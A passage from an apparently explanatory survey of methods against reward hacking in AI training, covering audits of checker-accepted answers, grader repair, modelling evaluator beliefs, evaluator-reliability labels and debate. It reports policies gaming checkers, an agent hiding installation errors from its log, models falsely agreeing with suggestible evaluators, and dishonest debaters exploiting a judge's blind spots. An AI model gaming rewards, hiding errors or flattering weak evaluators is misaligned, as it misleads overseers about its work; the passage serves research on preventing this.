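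Moya and colleagues use the truth differently, by auditing some of the answers the checker accepted. They first prove that some outside information is necessary. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right answer were the wrong one and vice versa, the checker's verdicts would be the same, so a training rule that uses only the verdicts would have to make the same update. An update that makes the wrong answer rarer in one case would make the right answer rarer in the other, so no such rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

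Let g be the direction in which training changes the policy to raise the checker's reward, and let p_A be the probability of giving one of the wrong answers that the audits have found. The corrected update is proportional to

$$g - \lambda\left(\nabla p_A - \frac{g^\top \nabla p_A}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The gradient ∇p_A is the direction that raises p_A fastest, so subtracting it makes the audited errors rarer. λ sets the strength of the correction. The fraction removes the part of the correction that would change how often the checker accepts answers. If the checker accepts every right answer, any probability taken from accepted wrong answers therefore goes to right ones. In a small simulation without this adjustment, right answers at first became rarer along with the wrong ones.

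One experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

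This is the most encouraging result for any remedy against an exploitable error, but the set-up was favourable. The wrong answers all came from copying the hint, so auditing one answer gave information about the others. Each audit should be less informative when errors have little in common, as with the 55 different wrong programs that Zhang found for one problem. The theorem that guarantees the method works also assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors. The auditor has to be right too, because one who shares the checker's blind spot would confirm its mistakes.

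Trusted information can also be used to repair the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's data removes about half of the mistaken rewards, and that hardening the automatic graders for agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Training model judges on the phrases that fool them also reduces exploitation, although new phrases can still fool them. These repairs work well on faults that someone has found, and they don't require a theory of the errors.

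### Modelling what the evaluator believes

When the evaluator sees only part of what the policy did, a designer can try to interpret the feedback in light of what the evaluator believed, instead of correcting it. For example, some raters approved of a robot hand because they thought it was grasping an object when it was only in front of the camera. They misjudged the clip, but their approval still showed that they wanted the hand to grasp the object. A training system that accounted for their mistaken belief could learn to reward grasping.

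Lang and colleagues prove how much a system could learn this way. They assume that it has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. Up to a constant, comparisons reveal only the evaluator's estimates, each of which averages the returns of everything that might have happened. Suppose D is a change to the returns that raises some and lowers others so that every average stays the same. An evaluator whose true values were G + D would then make exactly the same choices as one whose values were G. The return functions that fit the feedback are therefore

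$$\tilde G = G + D + \text{constant}, \qquad D \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, and ker B contains the changes to the returns that average to zero under those beliefs. Γ adds up the rewards of individual states into returns, and im Γ contains the returns that can arise this way. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes that belong to both ker B and im Γ. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the evaluator's values. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can determine them without further assumptions.

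In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. Success is worth 11 points either way. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback would be the same if success were worth 21 points with the command and 1 point without it. A system that inferred those values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

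The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Its default log is the same for a quiet installation as for no attempt, but returns have to come from the rewards of individual states. Changing those rewards enough to shift value from one outcome to the other would also change the evaluator's estimates for other logs, and the difference would show up in the feedback.

Lang and colleagues tried the idea on four settings from these two examples, with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs the system knew.

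| Setting | Ordinary RLHF selects | With the evaluator's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

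Modelling beliefs repaired three of the four cases. It failed in the first row because some ambiguity remained, but the second row was also ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck. In the last row, the evaluator still underrates the quiet installation by 2.25 points on average, but the agent no longer has to prove its work because the training system accounts for the evaluator's distrust.

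Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, the method can do worse than ordinary RLHF. They construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies.

Nobody could write down a real evaluator's probability for every sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Let λ_k(τ) be the strength of feature k in what happened, e_k(o) the strength that the evaluator believes it has, and w_k how much the evaluator values it. Then

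$$G(\tau) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\,w_k, \qquad \text{rating}(o) = \sum_k e_k(o)\,w_k$$

If the system knows the believed strengths, it can solve for the values w_k. In one of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, 1 to a story with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, 0 to a scary story with a moral lesson, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. The only solution is that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1, moral lessons at −1 and rule-breaking at −2.

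Another example shows how mistaken feedback can still be useful. An evaluator rates several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the evaluator doesn't notice a flaw in any of the programs, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a system could infer that flaws are good. Adding a program whose flaw the evaluator does notice solves this problem. In this example, the evaluator sees the two flawed programs as otherwise alike, so the difference between their ratings is the penalty for a flaw. The evaluator has still misjudged the first program, but the system accounts for that mistake.

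It is hard to know what the evaluator missed. The paper proposes taking the features and beliefs from a large pretrained model, which might represent human concepts well enough that a simple linear translation connects its representations to those concepts. The proposal is theoretical, without experiments. If the pretrained model misses the same flaw as the evaluator, it may also fail to represent that the evaluator missed it.

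### Telling the model about the evaluator's weakness

Harris and colleagues describe the evaluator in the prompt. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example has a label describing how reliable its feedback is. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, in the hope that the model will behave as such an evaluator would want.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

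| | Model agrees with the user | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, a model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. If all values of s are equally likely, a model that always agrees gets the same average reward as one that always judges correctly. A model with access to s can get more than either by correcting the user only when s is below 1.

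Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label that set suggestibility to zero, lower than any value in training. The model trained without labels falsely agreed 47.9% of the time and was right 51.5% of the time. These figures add up to nearly 100%, so it seems to have agreed with almost everything. Training with labels cut false agreement to 21.6% and raised accuracy to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit came from the labels' meaning rather than the extra text.

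The model learned to use the labels in six of the nine runs but remained as likely to agree as before in the other three, a difference the averages don't show. The untrained model already falsely agreed 47.4% of the time, so training had to overcome an existing tendency.

In the experiment with partisan answers to political questions, labels raised the even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%, recovering almost half of the drop from the model's original 82.0%. None of the training answers were neutral, so the model had to infer from examples of biased evaluators what an unbiased one would want.

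The arithmetic experiment was easier in this respect, because correcting a user who was wrong earned more than agreeing whenever s was below 1. With a real blind spot, there may be no examples where the correct answer earns more. The labels can also describe only weaknesses that someone has noticed. Another drawback is that a model that responds to these labels also learns how to behave toward a weak evaluator. The arithmetic model falsely agreed more often when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. A deployed model might behave similarly if it inferred from other clues that its user was easily satisfied.

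### Helping the evaluator see more

The most direct remedy for a blind spot is to show the evaluator what was missing. Lang and colleagues mention two ways to do this. Evaluators could inspect some of the agent's work in full and the rest only through its log, which resembles the trusted checks in the arithmetic task. They could also question the agent about what happened, but then they need a reason to believe its answers, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

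In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A model can win by pointing out a real fault in its opponent's case, which gives it an incentive to expose what the other leaves out. The judge only has to recognise the fault once a model has shown it. *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which Moya and colleagues cite, applies debate to training with model judges.

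In the earlier example of unanimous raters, an approved output had at most a 67% chance of being right because of hidden faults. If debate exposed four out of five of these faults, that maximum would rise to 91%.

The judge can still make systematic mistakes about the arguments. Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of simple claims, always the same ones. A debate decided by one randomly chosen claim would go wrong 1% of the time. But debaters choose their claims. A dishonest debater who knew the judge's weaknesses and could build a case on any of 500 unrelated claims would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong. An honest debater can also choose claims, and may be able to steer the argument away from that one or explain it differently.

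How much systematic error debate can tolerate therefore depends on both the judge's error rate and which side can steer better. A test on randomly chosen claims would give the same 1% error rate whichever side steers better. For the same reason, an audit of a checker's average error is a poor guide to what a trained policy will find.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could be a particular problem when the model is usually right. Suppose 90% of its answers are correct. A judge who trusts the model and accepts 98% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones gives the correct verdict 91% of the time. A more sceptical judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is correct 89% of the time. But Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.28 for the trusting judge and 0.70 for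 the sceptical one, so the sceptical judge gives training two and a half times as much signal. An experiment that reports only the judge's accuracy could therefore favour an oversight method that makes people more willing to believe the model.
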